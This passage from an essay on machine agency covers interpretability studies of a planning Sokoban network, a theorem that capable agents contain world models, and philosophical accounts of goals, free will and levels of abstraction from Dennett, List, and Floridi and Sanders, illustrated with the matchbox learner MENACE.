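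The network builds a route from these channels roughly as follows:

1. Activity starts next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small groups of weights extend it one square at a time. A "right" route grows rightwards from a box, and leftwards from a target that a box will reach from the left.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it.
4. Where two routes for one box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger remains.

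The weights in step 2 encode where a box ends up after a push, so the network has learned part of a world model, although it was not explicitly trained to learn one. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level despite having trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, an AI system that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. They regard the activity in the route channels as something like the value the network attaches to each push. They admit that it's an odd sort of value, because the route channels don't record how long a route is, even though training penalised the network for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target first, and the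 researchers used this to make it take a longer one. So "it prefers short routes" describes its usual behaviour well, but the preference comes from how fast routes grow and isn't represented anywhere as a goal.

### Designed and learned architecture

"Architecture" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The designed architecture is what the engineers specified before training, in this case three layers, a board-shaped memory and repeated passes. The learned architecture is the organisation that training produced in the weights, including the route channels and the rules for extending and erasing routes. A diagram of the designed architecture would not show a planner, whereas a diagram of ATreeC, which solved 57% of the levels, would show a search tree.

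Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. For trained networks, this question therefore has to be about learned architecture. The Sokoban network gives some support for answering yes. It fits Wentworth's narrower version of the problem less well, because he wanted the world model and the search process to be separate subsystems, and in this network the same weights encode the effect of a push and extend the search.

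The designed architecture still affects what training can produce. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes to recurrent Sokoban networks with different numbers of layers. A network with four layers had a more complete plan at first than one with two, but the smaller network kept working on its plan between moves and caught up. The number of layers changed when the planning happened, but the two networks solved almost the same share of levels.

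Language models offer a looser parallel. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes token by token, had a rhyme ready before it began a line of verse. The first line ended in "grab it", and the idea of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed that idea, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model settled on an ending and then found words that led to it, which is simpler than comparing several routes across a board. Whether such a plan belongs to the model or to the character it presents is a separate question.

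### Must a capable agent have a world model?

The Sokoban studies examine a few networks playing one game, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) attempts to prove a result about every sufficiently capable agent.

Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the depot and then returning to the charger, or several such sequences joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and action and never changes. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and doesn't act at random.

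The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, which Richens and colleagues express as a *regret bound*:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This must hold for every goal of depth *n* or less. With *δ* = 0.2, for instance, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on any goal where the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time. The agent can have any internal structure and can have been trained in any way.

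Suppose a delivery cart reaches the top of an icy ramp in 80% of its attempts. Someone can extract this number from the cart's policy by giving it the goal of trying the ramp ten times and either reaching the top at most *r* times or reaching it more than *r* times. The goal prescribes a different first move for each option, so the cart's first move reveals which one it is pursuing. If *r* is 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance of coming true, so the best possible cart pursues it. If *r* is 8, "at most 8" has a 62% chance, so the cart switches. The switch reveals that the cart succeeds about eight times in ten, without anyone having to watch it attempt the ramp. A less competent cart may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher.

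In general, let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the estimate extracted from the policy. The theorem states that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

For the ramp, with *P* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.2, the right-hand side is √(0.4 / (*n* − 1)). If the cart is competent at goals up to depth 11, the error is at most 0.2, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If it is competent up to depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.02. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs accurate information about individual steps to be competent at long tasks.

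The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the goal is to be at the top of the ramp after the next move, the best cart drives at the ramp whether that works 80% or 30% of the time, because no other move could get it there. We therefore can't infer the probability from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove that this limit is general by constructing an agent of this kind that behaves optimally whatever the probability is.

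They also tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, however. A player can't undo every push, so some states can't be reached from others. The network also has only one goal, and nobody can query it with either-or goals about ramps or boxes. Researchers learned what they know about its world model by examining its internals.

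*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions, allowing agents to act at random and to see only part of the state. For randomised agents, *δ* has to be below one half. Such a limit makes sense, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on any of the ramp goals without knowing anything about the ramp. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. Cifuentes's formula limits the error for the ramp to about 0.58 at depth 11 and 0.028 at depth 1,001. The result is close to useless for short goals, but randomness makes little difference once the goals are long.

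Cifuentes also shows that an agent can be less general than the original goals require. Those goals join a huge number of sequences with "or", one for every order in which the successes could occur, but goals made of only two sequences are enough.

### What it means to contain a model

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* would also apply to a lookup table like Block's with the right policy, although the title suggests something inside the agent. No row in the table would refer to a ramp or contain the number 0.8, but someone who queried enough rows could calculate the number.

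Richens and colleagues write that they have shown that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The term "world model" is loose enough that readers could take it to mean more than this. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply it to learned simulators, video generators, and even to policies, on the grounds that a policy implicitly contains a model.

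The first of three distinct claims is that information about the world is *recoverable* from the agent, meaning that some procedure can compute it from the agent's behavior or activations. The theorem establishes this much.

A stronger claim is that the agent *represents* the information, meaning that some state inside it stands for the fact in question. Probes are meant to show this, but a powerful enough probe could compute the fact itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a language model that navigates grids. Its decoder has to predict all the moves of a plan at once, from the same activations. If it predicted them one after another, its early predictions could shape the later ones, and some of the plan's structure would come from the decoder. Bush and colleagues use small probes and a comparison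 with the raw board for the same reason.

The remaining claim is that the representation *causes* the agent's actions, and an accurate probe isn't enough to show this either. When Taufeeque and colleagues used probes for the player's movement to redirect the Sokoban network, they succeeded in only 20.7% of cases. With the channels they had identified directly, they succeeded in 53.2%, which is still low partly because these channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box. Their explanation for the difference is that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

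Richens and colleagues also worry that causal tests may be circular, because researchers who alter an agent's model and expect it to adapt sensibly may already be assuming that it has a causal model of the world. That seems a fair objection to anyone who takes the adaptation for granted. But Bush and colleagues measured whether the network adapted, and it could have ignored their changes or got stuck.

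Changing the Sokoban network's activations on a few squares can alter its planned route across the board, including moves it won't make until much later. If a lookup table copied the network's policy, one could also recover the route through a level by looking up each move in turn, but rewriting the row for one position would change the move there and leave every other row as it was.

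## A thermostat and a chess computer: when a description in terms of goals is true

Researchers found the Sokoban network's plan by examining its activations, but most people who attribute goals to machines never look inside them. A homeowner may say that the thermostat is trying to warm the house, and a chess player may say that the computer is trying to capture her bishop. Such remarks can be useful whether or not they are true, and philosophers disagree about what would make them true.

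### One thermostat, three stances

Daniel Dennett introduced the best-known answer in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do.

From the *physical stance*, you predict a thermostat's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. When the strip bends far enough, it touches a contact, current flows, and the boiler lights. If you know the strip's properties and the air temperature, you can calculate when this will happen.

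From the *design stance*, you assume that the thermostat works as its makers intended. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 17, you predict that the boiler will come on. You would make the same prediction if someone had replaced the metal strip with a chip. This method works only while the device functions as designed. If someone pumps an alarm clock full of liquid helium, to take Dennett's example, you have to go back to using physics to predict what it will do.

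From the *intentional stance*, you treat the thermostat as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. In this case, you would reason that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes it is at 17 and believes the boiler would warm it, so it will turn the boiler on.

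Attributing beliefs to a thermostat doesn't help us predict its behavior any better than the design stance does. But hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its code, while a decent player can tell that it won't take a knight if that would lose it a rook. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so someone using the intentional stance can rule out most of the others.

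Dennett also holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being predictable by this strategy. His later definition, which List quotes, counts as an intentional system anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. A lectern doesn't qualify. You could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and you would correctly predict that it will stay put, but you could predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

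A description in terms of goals is only just true of a thermostat. Dennett is willing to grant it half a dozen beliefs, though he thinks even these are too generous because it has no concept of heat. If you connected it to other equipment, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose it could also see people shivering, knew about winters in Winnipeg, and bought its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs that suited it, so we would have better reason to say that its states are about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the transition from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world.

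Dennett's definition doesn't mention inner workings, but he thought it constrained them. Every addition to the thermostat makes its insides more complicated, and a system as versatile as a person needs an efficient way to store what it knows. He thought it was reasonable to guess that people do this with sentence-like structures in the brain, but he didn't think the success of the intentional stance proved it. His view is therefore a fairly radical separability view. He held that a pattern in behaviour makes something a believer, and that how the system produces the pattern is a separate question for science.

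### Patterns that nobody has to notice

This definition may seem to make a system's beliefs depend on who is trying to predict it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a critical essay by Stephen Stich, quotes an early passage in which Dennett treats attributing beliefs to an object as a pragmatic matter, whether or not the object "really" has them. Robert Nozick pressed the point with imaginary Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They have no more need to attribute beliefs to people than engineers have to attribute them to thermostats. Do people then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

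Dennett replies, much as Pylyshyn did with the pedestrian at the telephone, that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, and still overlook the real pattern that these movements share with all the others that would have placed the same order. Dennett says we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

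In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls a pattern real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing it bit by bit, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Suppose a picture has 900 dots in ten rows, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions can take far fewer. Ten bits are enough to single out one dot in 900, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes 90 bits and the rule adds little.

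His main example is a chess computer in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each square is on or off. If exactly three of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Some groups of squares travel across it as if they were moving objects, and one can in principle build a general-purpose computer from such groups, using around 10¹³ squares. That computer could play chess against itself.

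Predicting the chess computer's next move from the rule would mean following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks, but someone who recognised the game could just look for White's best move. That prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly, or stray squares may drift in and break the machine. Dennett thinks we accept this trade-off all the time, in science and in daily life, because a rough prediction is more useful than an exact one we can't work out.

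Dennett also accepts that one person's behaviour may contain two real patterns that conflict. Two acquaintances of a woman might ascribe somewhat different beliefs to her, and so disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each treats their own wrong predictions as noise, and over the years they predict her behaviour equally well. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. So on his view she is objectively an agent, but there may be no objective fact about exactly what she wants.

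### Evidence of agency, or agency itself

List uses Dennett's method but, as his comparison with the driving licence suggests, he treats its success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares this to gravity, which physicists have reason to believe in because it explains so much. He thinks the evidence that a system is an agent is especially good if we can't explain the system well in any other way.

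The difference matters for Block's lookup table, which would converse just as his Aunt Bertha does. Anyone who knew her could predict its replies from the intentional stance, which seems to make the machine a believer on Dennett's 1981 definition. List can say that the good predictions were evidence of belief, and that finding a table inside the machine showed this evidence to be misleading.

List's larger subject is free will, for which he sets three conditions. The first is *intentional agency*, the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The second is *alternative possibilities*, which means that the agent could do different things. The third is *causal control*, which means that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Judges draw a similar line between a planned crime and harm someone does while sleepwalking.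 List thinks AI systems could meet all three conditions, and he and Philip Pettit have defended a similar view of agency in companies.

List does not extend this to the thermostat or the chess computer. We can describe a chess computer as an agent that considers every legal move and chooses the best by its own standard, or as a system with a rule that takes it from each state (the position on the board) to the next. The second description leaves out goals and options, and List thinks it explains the computer's behaviour about as well. He thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choosing agent is clearly better than not doing so. The chess computer and the thermostat don't meet this condition, and insisting that they have free will would credit them with richer capacities than they plausibly have. We usually need agency to explain what people do, and List adds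 that the same would be true of an AI system so complex that other explanations were "practically infeasible".

Whether it is feasible to explain a system without mentioning goals depends on who is explaining it. Nozick's Martians could explain people this way, but most chess players could not do the same for a strong chess computer. A rule takes the computer from each position to the next, but nobody could write it out case by case, and the obvious short way to state it is that the computer picks the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the score to state the rule, we may not have got rid of choice. An engineer with the code can predict the moves by running it, but the same is true of an AI system of any size, given a big enough computer.

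List can reply that the Martians' skill affects what evidence they need, not whether people are agents. That seems right, but it also weakens his case against the chess computer. If people can have goals that the Martians don't need to mention, a chess computer can have goals that an engineer doesn't need to mention. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a target or an assignment of utility to outcomes. A program that stores the position and scores the possible results arguably has both, in a very simple form. His standard works better as advice about when to ascribe agency to a system we can't examine.

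Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a test that depends less on the explainer. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything that unites these behaviours and separates them from the rest of what the animal does. If only the goal unites them, describing the mechanism leaves something unexplained. A thermostat would fail this test, because the same bending strip switches the boiler every time. For the chess computer, the result depends on what counts as the mechanism. Its moves may have little in common as events in circuits, but the same search procedure produces them all.

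### Agent or device?

List's standard asks whether one description is clearly better than another, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to measure this. They consider a triangle that moves around a small walled grid containing four coloured balloons. An observer who sees only its movements compares two families of hypotheses. A *device* reacts in some regular way to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons, and usually takes the best available step. The observer starts out giving each family a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule,

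P(agent | moves) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ is the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to the observed moves, and *M*_d is the same for the device hypotheses.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along an open corridor towards the red balloon, without reaching it, and the other three balloons lie the other way. For the agent hypotheses, the chance that red is the goal is 1/4. The observer doesn't know how reliable the agent is, so the researchers' formula gives the first correct step a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, the next 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11. The other goals contribute almost nothing, so

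*M*ₐ ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

For the device hypotheses, the observer has to learn how the triangle reacts to an open square ahead. There are four possible moves, so the first step gets a probability of 1/4. After that the probabilities are 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, and

*M*_d = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

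Ten identical steps are easy to describe as a reaction. On a route with turns, the observer has to learn a reaction for each new situation, while a single guess about the goal still covers the whole route. In one of the researchers' examples, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. Its moves had a probability of e^−11.31 under the agent hypotheses and e^−18.16 under the device hypotheses, so the odds in favour of an agent were e^6.85, or about 944 to 1. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent.

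The results depend on which hypotheses the observer allows. One triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. The odds overwhelmingly favoured an agent if agents could change their goals, but a device if each agent had to keep one goal throughout. When another triangle moved at random, neither family of hypotheses described it well, but the observer had no third option and was 92% sure that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective, which puts their definition among those that make agency relative to an observer's frame of reference.

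"Agents and Devices" discusses the thermostat without calculating anything. "Start heating if it's colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case between device and agent. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is more clearly an agent. It plays well without any search, by reacting to the position. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but describing it as an agent only requires saying that its goal is to win at Go. A lookup table with the same moves would get the same score because the method considers only behaviour, which Block would consider a flaw.

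The length of a description in terms of goals also depends on how much planning the observer can do without having to spell it out. Orseau and colleagues consider an ideal observer whose device hypotheses include every possible program, with more weight on shorter ones. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can be described as a device by adding the length of the planner to the description. However long the observer watches, this extra length limits the odds in favour of an agent. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But the planning in the agent hypotheses isn't penalised, so everything may then look like an agent, and they propose a handicap on those hypotheses to correct for this.

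### What is left for a goal to do

Even if a delivery cart does have the goal of reaching the north depot, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument* raises the worry that this goal might have no effects. When the cart turns left, the physical state of its chip is enough to cause the turn. The goal supervenes on that state, and if many different states could have realised it, it isn't identical with any one of them. The turn doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, as a door's opening does when two people push it at once and either could have opened it alone. So the chip's state alone seems to cause the turn, and the goal merely accompanies that state. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, ask the same question about people, namely whether mental events can have effects beyond those of neural activity if they never vary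 independently of it.

List's answer draws on a 2009 paper he wrote with Peter Menzies. They look for the cause that makes the difference, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it and would still have happened in similar circumstances as long as the cause was present. The intention to vote makes the difference to the raised arm in this sense.

Suppose a thousand slightly different states of the cart's chip would all count as having the north depot as the goal, and the chip is in state 417. If it had not been in that exact state, it would probably have been in a very similar one, such as 418, and the cart would still have turned left. The exact state is therefore enough to produce the turn but doesn't make the difference to it. The goal passes both tests, because without it the cart would have been heading somewhere else and gone straight on, and with it the cart would have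 turned left in any of the thousand states.

The difference-maker isn't always the goal. If a fault in the chip meant that the cart turned left only in state 417, the exact state would make the difference. The level that contains the difference-maker therefore depends on how the system works, which engineers can investigate. Dennett has a similar example about people. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing its colour or lettering would affect the crowd much less than changing what it means to the people who can read it.

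Ohmura and colleagues object to tests of this kind. An experiment that appears to intervene on the cart's goal also intervenes on its chip, because you can't change the goal without changing the chip's state. They conclude that a real higher-level cause would need its own laws and would have to act before the physical change it brings about. They also complain that predicting a system from the intentional stance doesn't reveal the mechanism behind its behaviour.

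This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that a goal adds its own force to those in the chip, but List doesn't claim that. He says that physical states implement the goal, and that we should cite the goal when the action varies with it and not with the finer details. Kim's supporters may feel that this changes the subject from what produces the turn to what best explains it. But someone who wants to send the cart to another depot needs to know that the thing to change is its destination.

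### One state with two possible futures

A deterministic program seems to have no alternative possibilities, because its present state fixes what it will do next. List replies that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Suppose a system has four exact states, or microstates. Microstate 1 always leads to 3, and 2 always leads to 4. A coarser description groups 1 and 2 together as macrostate A, and assigns 3 to macrostate B and 4 to macrostate C.

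| Level | Present state | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Microstates | 1 | 3 |
| | 2 | 4 |
| Macrostates | A | B or C |

Macrostate A has two possible successors, even though every microstate has exactly one. (If 3 and 4 belonged to the same macrostate, A would have only one successor.) For List, what an agent can do depends on what is possible given its macrostate, because we describe agents at that level. A might be the state of a committee member who hasn't yet decided how to vote, B the intention to vote yes, and C the intention to vote no. She can form either intention, even if the physical state of her brain and surroundings already determines which one she will form.

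This doesn't require her to be unpredictable. List prefers not to drink alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still thinks the choice is his. A critic could reply that if a detail too fine to count as part of her thinking settles the vote, the outcome looks more like luck than choice.

Having more than one possible future at a higher level can't be enough for choice. A die has six if we describe it only as "a die in a shaken cup", even if mechanics determines how it will land. List can exclude the die because it has no beliefs or goals, but the chess computer is harder for him to classify. It has one possible opening move if we describe it by the position on the board and the rule for the next move, and twenty if we describe it as a player choosing among the legal moves. For List, the right description is the one that explains the computer best, so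 whether it has alternatives depends on the same disputed standard as whether it is an agent.

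## A learning program seen with and without its code

Whether a chess computer has alternatives may depend on how we describe it. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) go further and claim that whether a system is an agent at all can depend on the description. Their example is a program that learns. It counts as an agent when we observe only its interactions with its surroundings, because we see its behavior change with experience. Once we also read its code, we see that it has been following the same rules all along, and it no longer counts as an agent.

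With the delivery carts, the machinery changed while the behaviour stayed the same. Here the program stays the same and only what the observer takes into account changes, so it is puzzling that the verdict on the program's agency should change.

### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders build their claim on a few definitions. A *typed variable* is a name and the set of values it may take, called its type. An *observable* is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. If two researchers each record a person's height as a number *h*, one in feet and the other in metres, they are using the same typed variable but different observables. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

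A driver needs only one observable of a traffic light, its colour, with the type {red, amber, green}. This level leaves out the brightness of the light and how long it has been on. An engineer building the light might instead use its wavelength, which can be any positive number.

Some combinations of values never occur. The four lights at a crossing are never all green, for example, unless something is broken. The condition that picks out the permitted combinations is the system's *behaviour* at that level. A *gradient of abstraction* is a finite set of levels, each with its behaviour, plus relations that state which values at one level go with which values at another. In the case of the traffic light, the relation *R* pairs each colour with a band of wavelengths. The levels must also be consistent with each other. If *p* is the behaviour at the coarser level and *q* the behaviour at the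 finer one, then for every finer observation *c*,

*q*(*c*) ⇒ there is a coarser observation *a* such that *R*(*a*, *c*) and *p*(*a*)

Anything that can happen at the finer level must correspond to something that can happen at the coarser one. An engineer's specification that allowed blue light would fail this condition, because none of the driver's three colours corresponds to a blue wavelength.

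*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), also by Floridi and Sanders, gives three criteria for being an agent. A system is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is *autonomous* if it can also change its state without a stimulus. It is *adaptable* if it can change its transition rules, the rules by which its state changes. None of the criteria refers to beliefs, desires or even goals.

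An observer has to judge all three from the observables at a chosen level. A rock isn't interactive if you watch it from ten metres away for ten seconds, but it is if you watch it for long enough to see it erode.

### Matchboxes that learn noughts and crosses

Floridi and Sanders apply their criteria to Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses, and because it is made of matchboxes and beads, its "code" is easy to see.

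Menace plays noughts and always goes first. It has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions it can face, with rotations and reflections of the same position sharing a box. The coloured beads in a box stand for the possible moves. On Menace's turn, a human operator finds the right box, picks a bead at random and makes the move that matches its colour. After the game, the operator updates every box used. If Menace lost, the operator removes one bead of the colour picked from each box. If the game was a draw, the operator adds one bead of that colour, and if Menace won, three.

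Suppose the box for the empty board holds four beads each for corner, side and centre openings. The chance of a corner opening is then 4/12, or about 33%. If Menace opens in the corner and wins, the chance rises to 7/15, or about 47%. If it loses, the chance falls to 3/11, or about 27%. Michie played 220 games against his machine over 16 hours, and after about 20 games it was drawing consistently.

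Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent's moves, so it is interactive. It also counts as autonomous, because it makes its first move unprompted and its opponent's moves don't fully determine its later ones. But one game is too short to show whether its way of choosing moves changes, so at this level Menace isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

Someone who watches the whole tournament, still without opening a box, sees Menace play some moves more often and others less often as the games go on. As far as this observer can tell, its rule for choosing moves has changed because of the games it has played. Menace therefore meets all three criteria and is an agent.

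Now suppose the observer can count the beads, which makes them part of Menace's state. Menace has chosen its moves by the same rule in every game, drawing at random from the box for the current position. Only the number of beads has changed, so at this level its choice of moves is no longer adaptable. The observer might still wonder whether the rule for changing the counts also changes. The operator's instructions show that it doesn't, because they contain one fixed rule for wins, draws and losses. An observer who can also see these instructions finds no change of rule, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

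| What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moves in one game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The moves in many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bead counts as well | Yes | Yes | Not in choosing moves | No |
| The update rule as well | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The change from "yes" to "no" has a simple mathematical explanation. Let *s* be the position on the board and *b*ₖ the contents of the boxes after *k* games. The observer who sees only moves describes Menace by a probability for each move that depends on *s* and changes with *k*. The observer who sees the beads uses a probability that depends on *s* and *b* and never changes. The two are related by

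*P*ₖ(move | *s*) = *P*(move | *s*, *b*ₖ)

We can redescribe any learner this way by moving whatever the learning changes out of the rule and into the state. Similarly, the textbook's agent function takes the whole history of percepts as its input, so it can stay the same while the agent learns.

Hiding a mechanism can also make a simple machine count as an agent. Suppose a drinks machine switches its cooler on and off and raises its price after every hundred sales. If we can't see the thermostat or the sales counter, the machine responds to coins, changes state unprompted, and changes its rule for coins because of its dealings with customers, so it would be an agent. Floridi and Sanders's pendulum example leads to a similar result. They consider the pendulum autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable if we ignore air resistance. If we include air resistance, it becomes adaptable, and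 if we include the whistling sound it makes, it becomes interactive. It then seems to meet all three criteria, though few people would call it an agent.

The consistency condition does not help us choose between the verdicts on Menace. Every bead the operator draws corresponds to a legal move, and the bead counts explain exactly the shifts the tournament observer saw. The descriptions differ only in whether what happened counts as a change of rule or a change of state.

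### Choosing a level

People can be redescribed in the same way. When someone learns noughts and crosses, the strengths of connections between their neurons change. If a neuroscientist could include all these strengths in the state of the brain, and if they changed according to fixed biological rules, the person would be no more adaptable at that level of description than Menace is when its state includes the contents of its boxes. If that isn't a good reason to deny that people are agents, it isn't a good reason to deny that Menace is one. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently needs to justify describing them at different levels.

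Floridi and Sanders say that we can rank levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the available data, and how well they meet our needs for explanation and prediction. By these standards, the level with the beads often looks better than the level without them, because someone who knows the bead counts can state the exact chance of every move. If we always preferred the more informative level, neither Menace nor a person with a fully mapped brain would be an agent.

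They also associate the two levels with open-source software, whose users can read the code, and commercial software, whose users usually can't. This explains why people come to see programs differently, but it seems a poor reason for deciding whether a program is an agent, because a company could then turn its program from an agent into a non-agent by publishing the code.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* gives a more practical reason for choosing a level. It distinguishes the user's view of a program from the designer's and considers programs that follow a table of rules. If the table can't be modified, the designer can see a difference between the program and a human being. The paper concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. That seems reasonable for assigning blame, since the designer could have seen the table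 even if users could not. But it doesn't tell us which level to use if we only want to know whether something is acting.

Another possible reason is speed. The board changes with every move, but the beads stay the same throughout a game. Neurons fire in milliseconds, while the connections between them mostly change more slowly. We could treat the fast-changing part of a system as its state and the slow-changing part as its rule. Both Menace and people would then be adaptable, even when we can see inside them. This distinction doesn't depend on who can look inside, but it would also make the drinks machine adaptable, because its price changes slowly too. Perhaps the problem there is with the criteria, which require only that experience changes a system's rules, not that the change helps the system achieve anything.

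### The octopus's arm

Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that a system can meet all three criteria and still not be an agent, using the octopus arm as an example. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, the arm has to bend at the right points to bring the food to the mouth, and the arm's own nerves determine those points. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours.

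The arm is interactive because it can tell food from other things by touch and taste and respond accordingly. It is autonomous because it can move without instructions from the brain. Figà-Talamanca also considers it adaptable because it seems to store patterns of movement acquired from experience. This last claim is the least secure of the three, since he calls it most likely rather than established and notes that the octopus stores what it learns about particular objects in its brain.

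Suppose a severed octopus arm picks up food and bends exactly as it would have if it were still attached. With no mouth for the food to reach, we can't say whether the arm is fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching. Figà-Talamanca concludes that the arm's movements make sense as actions only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He thinks the same is true of AI systems. The software in a self-driving car may choose a new route when the road is blocked, but it is "driving" only because someone wants to go somewhere.

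Figà-Talamanca argues that we can describe what each sailor is doing, such as steering or giving orders, as intentional when we look at that sailor alone, even if the sailor's work, like the compass's movements, makes full sense only as part of running a ship. The compass is different because its movements have a purpose only for the person using it.

This argument shows that we can't always tell what a part is doing without looking at the whole, but the part may still be doing something. We might also be unable to tell what a sailor was doing if we only saw them pull on a rope for a few seconds. Figà-Talamanca has a stronger argument, that an agent needs *functional unity*, meaning it must both generate its own goals and pursue them. The arm pursues goals without generating them, and the brain arguably generates them but can't pursue them alone, so only the whole octopus does both. This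 is a form of the dependence view, because it makes the origin of a system's goals part of what agency is. The choice of level now matters less, but we have to decide where the system's boundary lies.

### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a definition of agency taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of them. They argue that we have to make a prior commitment before we can check each of these four conditions, not just the boundary, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

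In reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. The researcher decides where the agent ends and the environment begins. With Menace, for instance, we could include the operator in the agent or treat the agent as only the boxes, which never move anything. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from Nan Jiang, in which a program uses a neural network to process what it observes. We could draw the boundary around the whole network and the program's random-number generator, or only around the network's last few layers.

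Jiang showed that the choice of boundary between agent and environment affects properties such as which policy is optimal. Suppose the camera software on a delivery cart passes the planner only whether the road ahead is clear, and the planner makes the best use of this information. The agent's policy is optimal if the boundary is drawn around the planner alone, because the camera software then belongs to the environment. If the agent also includes the camera software, it receives the full camera image, and its policy isn't optimal because a better one would slow down for a child standing at the kerb.

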